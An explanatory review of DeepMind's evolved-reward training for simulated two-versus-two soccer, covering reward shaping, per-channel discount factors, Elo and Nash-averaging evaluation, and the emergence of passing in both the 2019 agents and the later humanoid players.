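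The two speed channels are shaping rewards. A beginner that moves at random will rarely score, but it will often happen to move towards the ball, which gives it something to learn from. But a player that runs towards the ball at 2 metres per second for ten seconds collects 2 points on each of 200 steps, or 400 points before weighting. If a goal counts as 1, equal weights would make chasing the ball worth far more than scoring. Liu and colleagues accept that badly scaled shaping rewards would lead to degenerate play, and they rely on the outer loop to find a better scale. Neither speed channel rewards passing or keeping a sensible distance from a teammate, so two teammates running at the same ball both earn the full reward.

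The reward for chasing the ball also has the flaw that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. A player that runs back and forth beside a stationary ball gains reward on every approach and loses none when it retreats. The reward for the ball's speed towards the goal, as described, isn't cut off at zero, so a player earns nothing overall when the ball travels five metres towards the opponents' goal and five metres back, apart from the effect of discounting. This reward is close to the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues, with a potential that rises as the ball nears the goal. The two aren't identical, because the potential at the end of a match depends on where the ball is, but this reward is much less exploitable than the one for chasing.

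### A discount factor for each channel

In Capture the Flag, one fixed discount factor applied to every event. In soccer, each channel j has a reward weight αⱼ (alpha) and can also have its own discount factor γⱼ. If rⱼ,ₜ is the reward from channel j at step t, the inner loop maximises

J = E[Σⱼ αⱼ(rⱼ,₀ + γⱼrⱼ,₁ + γⱼ²rⱼ,₂ + …)]

where Σⱼ means adding up the four channels and E is an average over matches. The outer loop evolves both the weights and the discount factors.

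With steps of 0.05 seconds, a discount factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or 5 seconds, while 0.999 gives 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, which is slightly longer than a whole match. The difference matters most for goals. A goal 20 seconds (400 steps) away keeps 1.8% of its value at 0.99 and 67% at 0.999. At the first step of a match, a goal in the last second is worth about 0.01% of its value at 0.99 and 41% at 0.999.

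Using 0.999 for everything would let the agent take distant goals into account, but it would also lengthen the horizon of the reward for chasing the ball. If a player moves towards the ball at a steady 1 metre per second for a whole match, the discounted total of that reward is about 100 at 0.99 and about 590 at 0.999. A smaller weight could cancel the increase. However, the critic would still have to predict how the player will run over the next 50 seconds, even though the next few seconds are enough for learning to reach the ball. With separate discount factors, an agent can look far ahead for goals and only briefly ahead for the ball. Liu and colleagues argue that this also makes the estimates easier to learn. In the versions with separate factors, the critic estimates each reward channel's return separately.

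The researchers don't explain exactly how evolution changes a discount factor, and the details could matter a great deal. Mutation multiplies a setting by 1.2 or 0.8, and they keep discount factors within valid limits. If mutation acts on γ itself, multiplying 0.99 by 0.8 gives 0.792 and cuts the horizon from 5 seconds to about a quarter of a second, while multiplying by 1.2 pushes γ to its upper limit. If it acts on 1 − γ, the horizon changes much less, to about 4.2 or 6.3 seconds.

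### A slower outer loop

The population has 32 agents, and the training system draws four at random for each match, without favoring players of similar skill. Every agent therefore plays with and against agents of all skill levels, although some matches will be one-sided.

Fitness is again an Elo rating based on match results, but a team's rating is the average of its members' ratings, not their sum. An agent is replaced only after a comparison with one randomly chosen agent, when its expected win rate against that agent is below 47%. That corresponds to a gap of

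400 × log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 21 points

Even a small rating gap takes a long time to develop. Soccer results depend heavily on chance, so Liu and colleagues made the ratings change very slowly. A win between equally rated teams adds only 0.05 points, whereas the usual chess settings would add 8 or 16. To gain 21 points against equally rated opponents, an agent has to win about 420 more matches than it loses. Lucky streaks therefore have little effect, but a quickly improving agent's rating lags behind its real strength.

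The first comparison comes after an agent has learned from 2 billion frames, and later ones follow at intervals of at least 400 million. A frame is one step of recorded play, counted each time the agent learns from it. For one player, 400 million frames equal about 444,000 full-length matches, but the agent plays far fewer because steps are reused. An agent that has just copied another must learn from 400 million frames before other agents can copy it, which stops an untested combination from spreading.

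In 50 billion frames, this schedule leaves room for about 120 comparisons per agent:

(50 − 2) / 0.4 = 120

Many of the comparisons change nothing, because the agent isn't far enough behind to trigger copying. When copying happens, each of the child's settings has a 10% chance of changing by 20%. Even if all 120 comparisons led to copying, each setting would mutate only about 12 times, compared with a maximum of about 22 in Capture the Flag. Twelve increases would multiply a weight by about nine, but a mixture of increases and decreases would change it much less. Mutation alone is therefore a slow way to search for good rewards.

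### Crossover

Crossover, which happens before mutation, adds further variety to the search. When a weaker agent copies a stronger one, it takes the whole network but has a 50% chance of keeping its own value for each setting. With four reward weights, it has a one in 16 chance of inheriting all four from the stronger agent and the same chance of keeping all its own, so it usually ends up with a mixture.

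Copying an agent's network without always copying its reward weights makes it harder for a poor weight to spread just because the agent plays well. Suppose one soccer agent has by far the best network but gives too much weight to chasing the ball. If each of the other 31 agents copies it once, all of them receive the network, but only about half receive the excessive weight. Many agents then have the same starting network but different rewards for chasing. If those with the smaller weight go on to win more, the reward is much more likely to be the cause than it would be if their networks were unrelated.

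Crossover only partly separates weights from policies, so the harmful weight still reaches 15 or 16 new agents. *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) describes a more complete separation, in which nine agents copy networks from one another but keep their own fixed settings. No setting can spread just because it was paired with a good network, but good settings can't spread either. Crossover is a compromise between this method and copying everything.

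Crossover can also separate values that work well together. With weight α and discount factor γ, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to about α / (1 − γ) over a long period. A chasing weight of 1 with a discount factor of 0.9 gives a total of 10, and so does a weight of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99, so two agents with these values place the same overall importance on chasing. If one copies the other, there is a 50% chance that the child takes the weight from one agent and the discount factor from the other, which changes the total to either 100 or 1. Giving each channel its own discount factor creates more pairs that crossover can separate.

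Another drawback is that the losing agent keeps half of its settings on average, which may include those that caused it to lose. Liu and colleagues didn't train a comparison population that copied all settings together, so it is unknown how much crossover reduced hitchhiking or whether its benefits outweigh these drawbacks. *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), DeepMind's follow-up with humanoid players, kept both crossover and the separate discount factors.

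### Three teams that beat each other in a cycle

Measuring progress was harder than in Capture the Flag, because the soccer game had no experienced human players or scripted bots to compare the agents against. The agents could only play one another, which can make Elo ratings misleading.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes two faults in Elo ratings. First, Elo assumes that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between paper and rock, although paper always wins. Second, an agent's rating depends on how many opponents of each kind take part. Adding scissors players to the tournament raises rock's rating, even though rock hasn't improved.

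The proposed remedy, Nash averaging, uses an imaginary game between two selectors. Each selector chooses a mix of agents, such as 70% A and 30% B, and scores according to how well its agents do against the other's. The method looks for a mix that no agent can beat on average. If one agent beats all the others, the mix is that agent alone. In rock-paper-scissors, it is a third of each. If several mixes qualify, the method takes the most even one. Each agent's rating is its average result against the mix.

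In one example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Adding a copy of C gives B the highest simple average, because B now has two opponents it can beat. Nash averaging gives A and B a third of the weight each and splits the remaining third between C and its copy. All four agents still receive a rating of zero, meaning none is better than the others.

To choose opponents for their tests, Liu and colleagues had ten soccer teams, trained with a range of earlier methods, play a million matches. Nash averaging then gave weight to only three of the teams.

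| Team | Elo rating | Rank among the ten | Matches won or drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,016 | 5th | 59.7% against B |
| B | 1,084 | 1st | 71.1% against C |
| C | 1,069 | 2nd | 65.3% against A |

Based on Elo ratings alone, B is the best team and should beat A about 60% of the time (Liu and colleagues put it at 62%), but B won only 40.3% of its matches against A. The percentages in the table include draws, so they don't quite prove that each team beats the next more often than it loses. The weights do show this, because an unbeatable mix can include all three teams only if they form a cycle or are exactly equal. A researcher who tested new agents only against B, the top-rated team, could have mistaken skill at countering B's style for general skill.

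The new agents therefore played against all three teams. Their score was the average goal difference, weighted by each team's share of the mix. Since the first goal ends the match, this average is the proportion of wins minus the proportion of losses. A score of 0 means an agent does as well as the mix, and 0.2 means its wins exceed its losses by 20 percentage points.

The quality of this standard depends on the ten teams it is based on. If none of them defends well, a high score tells us little about how an agent would cope with a strong defence. The weights can also be very sensitive to small changes in the results. In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change shifts the weights from an even split between two agents to one agent alone. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) argues that Nash averaging may judge agents on just a few tasks when much more data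 is available, and that it gives researchers no way to make some tasks count for more. In soccer, seven of the ten teams had no influence on the scores.

The problem with Elo also arises outside games. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who improve their models to raise the models' Elo ratings. The models came to specialise in the skills that the test questions covered most often. Ordinary Nash averaging compares two sides, so it works for soccer but doesn't fit a language model test, which involves at least three: two models and the question.

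However, Liu and colleagues used Nash averaging only to evaluate agents after training. During training, the outer loop still used Elo to choose which agents to copy. Balduzzi and colleagues had warned about this use of Elo in particular, and population-based training makes the problem worse because it fills the population with near-copies. If half of the 32 agents descend from one ancestor, an agent that beats that family's style gains rating points in many of its matches, even if it loses to most other styles. The outer loop may then copy its policy and some of its reward weights into other agents.

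## What did the soccer rewards come to emphasize, and did teamwork follow?

During training, the soccer agents' rewards first emphasized running towards the ball, then scoring goals, and later not conceding them. Teammates crowded around the ball at first, but later spread out and exchanged long passes. Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning simple rewards can lead to teamwork even when the rewards don't themselves encourage it. Their evidence that the agents learned some teamwork is fairly good, but it's much less clear that evolving the rewards produced it, because they report no population trained on the same rewards with fixed weights.

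### From chasing the ball to winning the match

| Reward channel | Weight | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Larger than the conceding penalty early in training | Rose |
| Conceding | Shrank towards zero, then grew late in training | Rose |
| Speed towards the ball | Quickly lost relative importance | Fell |
| Speed of the ball towards the goal | No trend described | Rose |

Evolution raised the discount factor in versions that used a single one for all reward channels. In versions with a separate factor for each channel, evolution lowered the one for chasing the ball once the agents had learned to move.

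Both changes to the chasing reward reduced a conflict with scoring. The first goal ends the match, so a player that scores gives up whatever it would have earned by chasing the ball afterwards. Suppose a goal is worth 1, plenty of time remains, and the player would otherwise keep approaching the ball at an average of 1 metre per second. With a chasing weight α and a discount factor γ, that chasing is worth about

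α / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.99, this comes to 100α, so a player with a chasing weight above 0.01 earns more by letting the match continue than by scoring. With γ at 0.9, it comes to 10α, and the threshold rises to 0.1. Lowering either the weight or the discount factor therefore makes finishing the match more worthwhile.

The speed rewards still mattered to trained agents. In one of their videos, Liu and colleagues plot each agent's estimate of its future reward over a match, broken down by reward channel. The two speed rewards make up most of the estimate early in a match, but the rewards for scoring and conceding dominate once one team has a clear advantage.

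The penalty for conceding shrank early in training and grew later. An agent with no penalty still has some reason to defend, because a goal for the opponents ends its own chance of scoring, but its reward doesn't distinguish a loss from a draw. For example, a risky style might win 55% of matches and lose 45%, while a cautious one wins half and draws the rest. If a goal is worth 1 and there is no penalty for conceding, the risky style earns more, 0.55 against 0.5, leaving aside discounting and the speed rewards. With a penalty of 1, the cautious style earns 0.5 against 0.1. The outer loop counts a draw as half a win, so the cautious style also scores higher there, by 0.75 to 0.55. The early decline in the penalty therefore moved the agents' rewards further from the match result, and the later growth brought them closer.

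Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score before they learn to defend. They don't test why a small penalty would help at the start. Perhaps a beginner can prevent so few goals that penalizing it for conceding them mostly adds noise. Their statistics on the agents' play don't measure defending directly, so the evidence for this order of learning comes mainly from the reward weights.

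The early changes probably came more from copying than from mutation. In the first 10 billion frames of training, an agent goes through about 20 comparisons with other agents. Even if every comparison led to copying, a weight would mutate only about twice, and two downward mutations would leave it at 64% of its starting value. If the chasing weight lost much of its importance by then, this was probably mainly because agents with lower starting weights won and were copied. The conceding penalty grew late in training. A tenfold increase takes about 13 upward mutations, slightly more than the total expected in 50 billion frames, so some agents had probably kept a larger penalty throughout, and their values spread once defending became useful.

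### Spreading out and passing further

The agents' average speed towards the ball rose quickly early in training and then gradually declined. The share of time that teammates spent at least 5 metres apart fell at first and then rose. This order fits the change in the rewards. The link between reward and behaviour is more direct here than the one between the conceding penalty and base defence in Capture the Flag, because the chasing reward is given for exactly the behaviour that declined.

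Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two teammates kicked the ball one after the other, and an interception whenever the next kick came from an opponent. The overall frequency of each hardly changed during training. But passes of more than 10 metres increased dramatically, until they were as common as interceptions over that distance, which stayed about the same. Short passes must therefore have become rarer.

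The trained agents had equal numbers of long passes and long interceptions, which is better than they would have done by kicking the ball far without looking, even though the opponents were also trying to get it. If each of the other three players were equally likely to reach a blind kick first, the teammate would get the ball a third of the time, and interceptions would be twice as common as passes.

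A wild kick that a teammate happens to collect counts the same as a deliberate pass. Long passes also become easier because teammates stand further apart, so the two trends are not independent signs of teamwork.

The videos add some evidence that the agents pass intentionally. Liu and colleagues point to a recurring move in which a player near the sideline sends the ball to a teammate in the centre, who often seems to anticipate the pass and changes direction to receive it. That is harder to explain as luck, but the researchers chose the examples and don't report how often the move succeeded or failed.

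### Does a player react to its teammate?

An agent that cooperates should behave differently depending on where its teammate is. To measure this, Liu and colleagues introduced counterfactual policy divergence. At each step of a match, they change one part of what the player observes, such as the teammate's position, and check how much the player's choice of action would have changed. They repeat this with ten alternative positions per step.

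The follow-up study with humanoid players, *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, gives a formal definition. Let s be the original scene and s′ the same scene with object b moved to a random place on the pitch. Then

CPD(b) = E[D(π(· | s′) ‖ π(· | s))]

where π(· | s) is the policy's probability distribution over actions in scene s, and E is an average over scenes and alternative positions. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if they are identical.

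The soccer policies choose each action from a bell curve. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and centres d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). If moving the teammate changes a player's average acceleration from 0.2 to 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.3, the divergence is 0.36/0.18, or 2. If the player acts more randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the same change gives a divergence of only 0.5.

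The ball's position had the strongest influence on the agents, and that influence peaked early. The influence of the other players' positions barely grew until about 5 billion training steps, while the agents were mostly chasing the ball. It then grew as the agents spread out. The teammate affected a player's actions more than either opponent did, especially between 5 and 20 billion steps. Liu and colleagues infer that the agents learned to make use of a teammate before they paid much attention to opponents.

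Some of that growth may have come from the agents acting less randomly. Evolution gradually reduced the inner loop's bonus for varied actions. Less varied actions mean a smaller σ, which can raise the divergence even if moving the teammate changes the player's average action no more than before.

Comparing the teammate's influence with the ball's at the same stage of training largely removes this problem, because σ affects both. The humanoid study reports such comparisons. After about five hours of training, moving the ball changed a player's policy 40 times as much as moving its teammate, and 700 times as much as moving either opponent. After 80 billion steps, the ball's influence was less than five times the teammate's and ten times either opponent's. The humanoids are different players with far more complex bodies, but these results suggest that attention to other players can really increase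 during this kind of training.

An agent that reacts to its teammate isn't necessarily helping it, since a selfish player trying to beat its teammate to the ball also has to know where the teammate is. The 2019 measurements cover only agents without memory, because the researchers couldn't apply their method to policies with memory. The agents they measured were weaker than the best ones in the study.

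### A test of passing

The researchers also set up a situation in which passing should help. One player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of it in the middle of the pitch, and a teammate is free on the left or the right. They tested two versions of the same agent, one saved after 5 billion training steps and the other after 80 billion. The table gives the total passes and interceptions over 100 attempts, counting only the first 100 steps (five seconds) of each.

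| Training steps | Teammate's side | Passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Left | 0 | 100 |
| 5 billion | Right | 31 | 90 |
| 80 billion | Left | 76 | 24 |
| 80 billion | Right | 56 | 27 |

In total across both sides, passes rose from 31 to 132 and interceptions fell from 190 to 51. These are counts rather than success rates, because one attempt can contain more than one event. For example, the less experienced agent, with its teammate on the right, produced a combined 121 passes and interceptions in 100 attempts.

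Some of the passes may have been accidental. According to Liu and colleagues, the less experienced agent always tried to dribble the ball by itself, wherever its teammate stood, yet it completed 31 passes when the teammate was on the right and none when it was on the left. Perhaps it tended to lose the ball towards the right, where a teammate could sometimes pick it up. With more experience, its passes rose modestly on the right, from 31 to 56, and from 0 to 76 on the left. A fixed habit of kicking one way would not easily explain the increase on the left, especially as the same agent also passed well to the right.

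The trained player therefore seems to take its teammate's position into account when it kicks. In one recorded attempt, it passes to the teammate and gets the ball back, as human players do to get past a defender. This is the most direct evidence of teamwork in the study, but it comes from a single agent in a single arrangement of players. Liu and colleagues also don't specify which agents controlled the opponents, and different opponents in the two stages could have affected the number of interceptions.

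### Which parts of the system won matches?

Passing more doesn't necessarily help a team win. To see what made the agents stronger, Liu and colleagues ran a tournament of 50,000 matches between the best teams from five populations, each trained for 50 billion steps. All five populations evolved their settings. Each version in the table adds one component to the version above it. The last column gives its expected score against that version, calculated from the ratings, with a draw worth half a win.

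| Version | Elo rating | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for goals only, no memory | 898 | – |
| Speed rewards added | 956 | 58% |
| Memory added to the critic | 1,006 | 57% |
| Separate discount factors added | 1,069 | 59% |
| Memory added to the policy | 1,071 | 50% |

The speed rewards, the critic's memory and the separate discount factors each brought a similar improvement, while memory in the policy made almost no difference. The tournament included only one population per version, so luck in training could account for part of any difference between versions.

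The speed rewards helped most at the beginning of training, when agents that had them quickly started to beat an opponent that acted at random. Agents with these rewards and evolving weights did better than agents without them. But the second group lacked both the rewards and the evolving weights, so this comparison can't show whether the weights had to evolve.

Evolution as a whole also helped. The baseline was a population without evolution, and the evolving population improved quickly once copying began at 2 billion steps. But copying spreads strong networks as well as good settings, so this improvement is only weak evidence of what the rewards in particular contributed.

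Liu and colleagues picked three outside teams as a more varied test. Against these teams, agents with memory in both networks and separate discount factors took 15 billion steps to reach an average goal difference of 0.2. Similar agents with a single discount factor took 35 billion steps but were stronger by the end of training.

Liu and colleagues note that the version with separate discount factors nevertheless won the internal tournament. They conclude that the training population was less varied than the outside teams, so an agent could do well within it without doing as well against others. That may be right, but the tournament left out the version that did better against the outside teams, which had memory in both networks and a single discount factor. Nobody knows whether that version would have beaten the tournament winner. If it had, both tests would have ranked the two versions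 the same way, and separate discount factors would have sped up learning but made the final result somewhat worse.

Giving the policy memory helped slightly in the tournament but seemed to make agents weaker against the outside teams. Liu and colleagues suggest that a policy with memory may adapt too closely to the playing styles in its own population, which raises the same concern about variety.

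### Which settings did evolution really select?

In any single population, a setting may have spread only because the agents that had it also had good networks. To check for this, Liu and colleagues ran the same training three times with a version of the agent that had no memory, using different random starting conditions each time. They argue that a setting that matters should evolve similarly in each run, while one that doesn't should evolve differently because other settings will determine which agents are copied.

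Two settings followed consistent paths: the critic's learning rate, which tended to fall, and the entropy cost, which is the size of the bonus for varied actions. The policy's learning rate was less consistent, so Liu and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on how fast the critic learns than on how fast the policy does.

Agreement across three runs makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. If a setting were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all three runs would move in the same direction a quarter of the time. Mutation is also biased slightly downward, so after 12 random steps a setting has about a 61% chance of being below its starting value, and three independent runs would all end lower about 23% of the time. A close match between whole curves is stronger evidence than a shared direction. The bias also applies to the policy's learning rate, so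 it doesn't explain why that setting was less consistent.

When discussing the repeated runs, Liu and colleagues cover only the two learning rates and the entropy cost. They don't say whether the reward weights evolved consistently across those runs, or whether the repeated version included the speed rewards. The decline in the chasing weight and the fall and rise of the conceding penalty could therefore reflect selection, luck or both.

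The evidence is slightly better for the discount factors. The factor rose in versions that had only one. In the version with four separate factors, the one for chasing fell while the other three, including those for scoring and conceding, rose. Both results suggest that goals need a long horizon. A general bias in mutation would not explain the fall in the chasing factor, because it would have pushed all four in the same direction.

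### Did selfish rewards lead to cooperation?

Liu and colleagues describe the shaping rewards as simple, individual, and not themselves conducive to cooperation. That is true of the reward for chasing the ball, which draws both teammates to the same spot.

The other three rewards apply to both teammates. Both are rewarded when their team scores and penalised when it concedes, so a player that passes to a better-placed teammate earns as much from the goal as the scorer. The reward for the ball's speed towards the goal depends only on the ball, so a player can earn it from a teammate's kick. At 20 steps per second, moving the ball 10 metres closer to the goal adds up to about 200 points before weighting and discounting. A long forward pass earns this much for both players, but they lose most of it if an opponent intercepts the ball and sends it back. None of these rewards is specifically for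 passing, but together they give the agents good reasons to pass forward to a teammate.

It is therefore less surprising that teamwork appeared as the chasing reward lost importance. The remaining rewards were mostly ones the two teammates share. Evolution may have contributed by reducing the one reward that pulled them towards the same place. To test this, the researchers could have trained two populations with the same four rewards at fixed weights, one with the starting values and the other with a low chasing weight, while everything else evolved as before. If the second population had learned to pass as well as the original agents, a sensible choice of fixed weights would have been enough.

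Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) used *Arena*, a software toolkit from Tencent, to train an agent in this soccer game through self-play. They used fixed reward weights of 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding, 0.001 for chasing the ball and 0.002 for moving it towards the goal. Against an opponent that acted at random, their agent scored 80%, counting draws as half a win. That beat the 65% scored by DeepMind's basic version without population-based training, but did not beat the versions with it. The learning algorithm also differed, and there are no figures on passing, so this result shows only that an agent can learn to win with a small, fixed chasing weight.

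*Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (Samtani, Leiva and Ruiz-del-Solar, 2021), a study from the University of Chile, provides better evidence about teamwork. It used a fixed reward designed by hand. In a match of 900 steps, a goal is worth 90 points, while approaching the ball from the far corner of the pitch earns about 1. Moving away from the ball loses as many points as approaching it gains, so a player can't collect points by running back and forth. The agents first practised scoring alone, then played one against one, and finally played in pairs against pairs of agents from the one-against-one stage.

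In this study too, long passes became as common as long interceptions, and the players passed to each other directly. Speed towards the ball rose at first and then dropped sharply, even though the reward for approaching the ball stayed the same. A similar drop in DeepMind's agents therefore need not come from a smaller weight on the reward for chasing the ball. But the Chilean agents' speed towards the ball later rose again, and the training method that produced more passing also produced faster running at the ball. Teams that spread out more did not pass more. The agents seem to have learned some teamwork in a different way.

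Samtani and colleagues say their agents coordinate less explicitly than DeepMind's. Evolved rewards could explain the difference, but so could DeepMind's much longer training or its stronger opponents. The opposing pairs in their Chilean study had never learned to play with a teammate, so they couldn't coordinate at all. Samtani and colleagues needed just under 40 million steps of play, which they put at less than 0.1% of DeepMind's total. That comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because DeepMind's total counts a step again each time an agent learns from it.

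Competition can produce teamwork outside soccer too. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek with a simple objective and standard reinforcement learning. As each side adapted to the other, the agents went through six phases of strategy, many of which required coordination and the use of objects as tools. Teamwork in soccer may also have come mainly from the pressure to beat improving opponents, and the evolving weights may mostly have kept the reward for chasing the ball from interfering with it.

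## Did the scheme still work with humanoid players and more rewards?

The scheme still worked when DeepMind gave its soccer players humanoid bodies, but only after the players had learned to move by imitating people and had practised with the ball. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, all three populations that trained this way became strong. Adding two rewards for teamwork then made the teams weaker, although evolution could lower the weights of those rewards. DeepMind returned to fixed reward weights in its later work with real robots.

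### Learning to move before learning to play

The 2019 players had three controls, while a humanoid has 56 joints and chooses a target position for each one every 0.03 seconds, or 1,500 times in a 45-second match. DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* reports that earlier humanoids of this kind began by twitching randomly and quickly fell over. A player that can't stand will hardly ever reach the ball, so even a reward for chasing it gives the player little to learn from.

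The researchers therefore split training into three stages. In the first, they cut 1 hour and 45 minutes of recorded movement by human soccer players into 1,245 snippets of four to eight seconds. They trained a separate policy to reproduce each snippet, and then one network to imitate all the policies. This network receives the state of the body and a list of 60 numbers, called a motor intention, and outputs commands for the joints. From then on the network stayed fixed, and the players learned to choose motor intentions instead of joint positions.

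Choosing a motor intention helps because even a random one produces coordinated, human-like movement. It doesn't reduce the number of values to choose, which rises slightly from 56 to 60. The recordings did not track the ball, so the players learned nothing about kicking in the first stage. About 100 of the snippets included contact with the ground, such as goalkeepers' dives and slide tackles, which the researchers expected to help the players get up after a fall.

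In the second stage, players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling the ball alongside a moving target, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant target. Each drill had its own evolving population and its own shaping rewards. Fitness was the player's score on the drill. In dribbling, for example, each step scored e^(−d/2), where d is the distance between the ball and the target. This gives 0.61 at one metre and 0.14 at four. The outer loop's task was easier than in soccer, because the score meant the same thing throughout training and didn't depend on an opponent.

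For each drill, the researchers then trained another network to imitate the best player without seeing the target. The dribbling network, for example, learned to dribble without aiming at any particular place. These four skills guided the players in the third stage, full matches of two against two.

Two changes to the match rules since 2019 matter for the rewards. Players now collide instead of passing through one another, and a match continues after a goal, with everyone restarting from random positions. Because play continues, a player that scores can still earn rewards for chasing the ball. But the goal rewards no longer coincide with the match result, just as a count of captures would not in Capture the Flag.

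### What the outer loop now evolved

During matches, the inner loop maximised the internal reward minus a penalty for straying from the drilled skills:

J − λ E[Σ D(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄)]

J is the sum over the four reward channels, each with its own weight and discount factor, as in 2019. The player's policy is π, the drilled skills are μ₁ to μ₄, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The skills' shares in a mixture are β₁ to β₄, which add up to 1. Σ runs over the steps of a match, and λ (lambda) sets the overall strength of the pull.

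Comparing the player with a mixture lets it switch between skills. If it behaves exactly like skill i, the penalty at that step is at most −ln βᵢ before multiplication by λ. With equal shares, this limit is ln 4, or about 1.4, however little the player resembles the other three skills. A player can therefore shoot without a large penalty for not dribbling at the same time. The trained players did switch: for most of a match they moved most like the target-following skill, but around a kick they moved less like it and more like the three ball skills.

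The outer loop evolved 13 settings (the four reward weights, four discount factors, four shares and λ), along with others such as learning rates. The researchers don't report the values these settings reached, so we can't tell whether the outer loop reduced the drills' influence as the players improved.

The researchers had also changed one of the rewards by hand, independently of evolution. In 2019, both teammates received the full reward for running at the same ball, but in the humanoid version only the teammate closer to the ball receives it. The researchers say the two speed rewards don't directly encourage coordination, and neither rewards passing or spreading out. But the new condition removes much of the second player's reason to join the chase.

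Each population had 16 agents, half as many as in 2019. For every match, the system drew two agents and put two copies of one against two copies of the other. This avoided a weakness of the Capture the Flag ratings, which estimated the strength of teams of identical agents without testing them. The system recorded how often each agent beat every other agent, giving less weight to older results, and used Nash averaging to compute fitness. The 2019 work had used Nash averaging only to evaluate finished agents.

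Selection was fairly weak. The least fit agent was replaced, but the parent of its replacement was chosen at random, regardless of fitness. Good rewards therefore helped an agent survive without making it more likely to be copied. This probably kept the population varied, but it also means a better reward weight would have spread slowly.

### From crowding the ball to dividing the work

To measure how well teammates shared the work, the researchers compared two amounts of time:

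division of labour = 1 − (time with both teammates within 2 metres of the ball) / (time with at least one of them there)

If at least one teammate is near the ball for 40% of a match and both are there for 10%, the score is 0.75. The score fell during roughly the first 24 hours of training, as both players crowded around the ball. Limiting the chasing reward to the closer player did not prevent this, perhaps because the other could still earn the reward by overtaking its teammate. The score then rose to over 0.85 by the end of training, after 80 billion steps and six weeks, which means that when one player was near the ball, its teammate was there too less than 15% of the time. The teammate was often heading up the pitch instead.

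Passing also increased. At the end of training, 6% of ball touches were passes of at least 5 metres. This figure is low partly because a dribbling player touches the ball many times. About 40% of these passes travelled more than 10 metres, compared with less than 20% after one day of training.

A controlled test gave weaker results. One player starts deep in its own half with the ball, its teammate waits on the left or right wing, and two defenders stand in the middle. If the player's first kick goes forwards, it scores 1 when the ball goes towards the teammate's side and 0 when it goes towards the other. The attempt scores 0.5 if the player kicks backwards or a defender reaches the ball first. The average score dropped below 0.5 early in training and ended at about 0.6, so the share of attempts with a kick towards the teammate's side was only about 20 percentage points higher than the share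 with a kick towards the other side.

The researchers also measured off-ball scoring opportunity, a statistic from human soccer analysis. It multiplies the chances that a pass reaches a place on the pitch, that the receiver controls it there, and that a shot from there goes in. It rose during training even though no reward depended on it. But the researchers refitted the measure at each stage to the players' current running speed and scoring record, so some of the rise could have come from faster running and better shooting rather than better positioning.

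These results don't show that the evolved weights produced the teamwork, because no population trained with fixed weights. The most direct evidence of how the rewards worked comes from a single play that ends in a goal. The reward for chasing the ball made up most of the player's estimate of future reward. The ball's speed towards the goal became important when the player kicked from deep in its own half, and scoring became important at the final shot. But a reward's share of the estimate doesn't reliably show how much it influenced the player. If chasing the ball will earn the same amount whichever way the player kicks, it can make up most of the estimate without affecting the choice of kick.

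### Four versions of the training

The researchers tested the parts of the method by training three populations of 16 players with each of four versions of it. They then rated the best players against 13 fixed opponents. All four versions used the movement network from the first stage.

| Version | Rewards in matches | Drilled skills | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Goals for and against, two speed rewards | Yes | All three populations reached a similarly high level |
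| Goal rewards only | Goals for and against | Yes | Very poor in all three: players scored but moved slowly and could not get up after a fall |
| No drilled skills | Same as standard | No | Poor and variable: in two populations players rolled along the ground, and in the third they ran but fell on the ball and hit it with their hands |
| Teamwork rewards added | Standard plus two teamwork rewards | Yes | Good, but generally weaker than standard |

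The version trained only on goal rewards did better than the Capture the Flag agent trained only on match results, which learned nothing. Players that already know how to run and kick sometimes score by accident, which gives the inner loop something to reinforce. Drilled skills can therefore partly replace shaping rewards, though these players still moved badly.

The players without drilled skills also had evolving reward weights, but they still rolled and handled the ball. None of the four rewards encouraged staying upright, so no combination of weights would have directly discouraged rolling. No reward or rule discouraged handling the ball either.

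The fourth version is the most informative about evolving rewards. It had two extra rewards, one for a player who kicked the ball towards its teammate and one for teammates who spread out to control more of the pitch. Its players got up, ran and controlled the ball about as well as the standard ones, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly on average. This figure compares the best agents from each version, so it is less certain than the difference in ratings, which is based on three populations per version.

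A conflict between rewards would explain the slower ball. A sideways pass earns the reward for kicking to a teammate without bringing the ball closer to the goal, and holding a wide position can earn the spreading reward when a run forwards would be more useful. But the outer loop is meant to settle such conflicts. It could have reduced both new weights almost to zero, leaving the players with nearly the same rewards as in the standard version, so with a perfect search the longer list of rewards should have done at least as well.

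The researchers suggest that evolution worked less well with the larger number of settings, possibly because 16 agents were too few. Two more rewards add two weights and two discount factors, raising the number of settings from 13 to 17, which is more than the number of agents. The harm was also fairly small, since these teams still played well. A small disadvantage is hard to detect when agents also differ in skill and all their settings vary at once. Choosing parents at random would have made it even slower to remove a bad weight. If mutations were as small as in 2019, it would also have taken many mutations to shrink a weight almost to zero.

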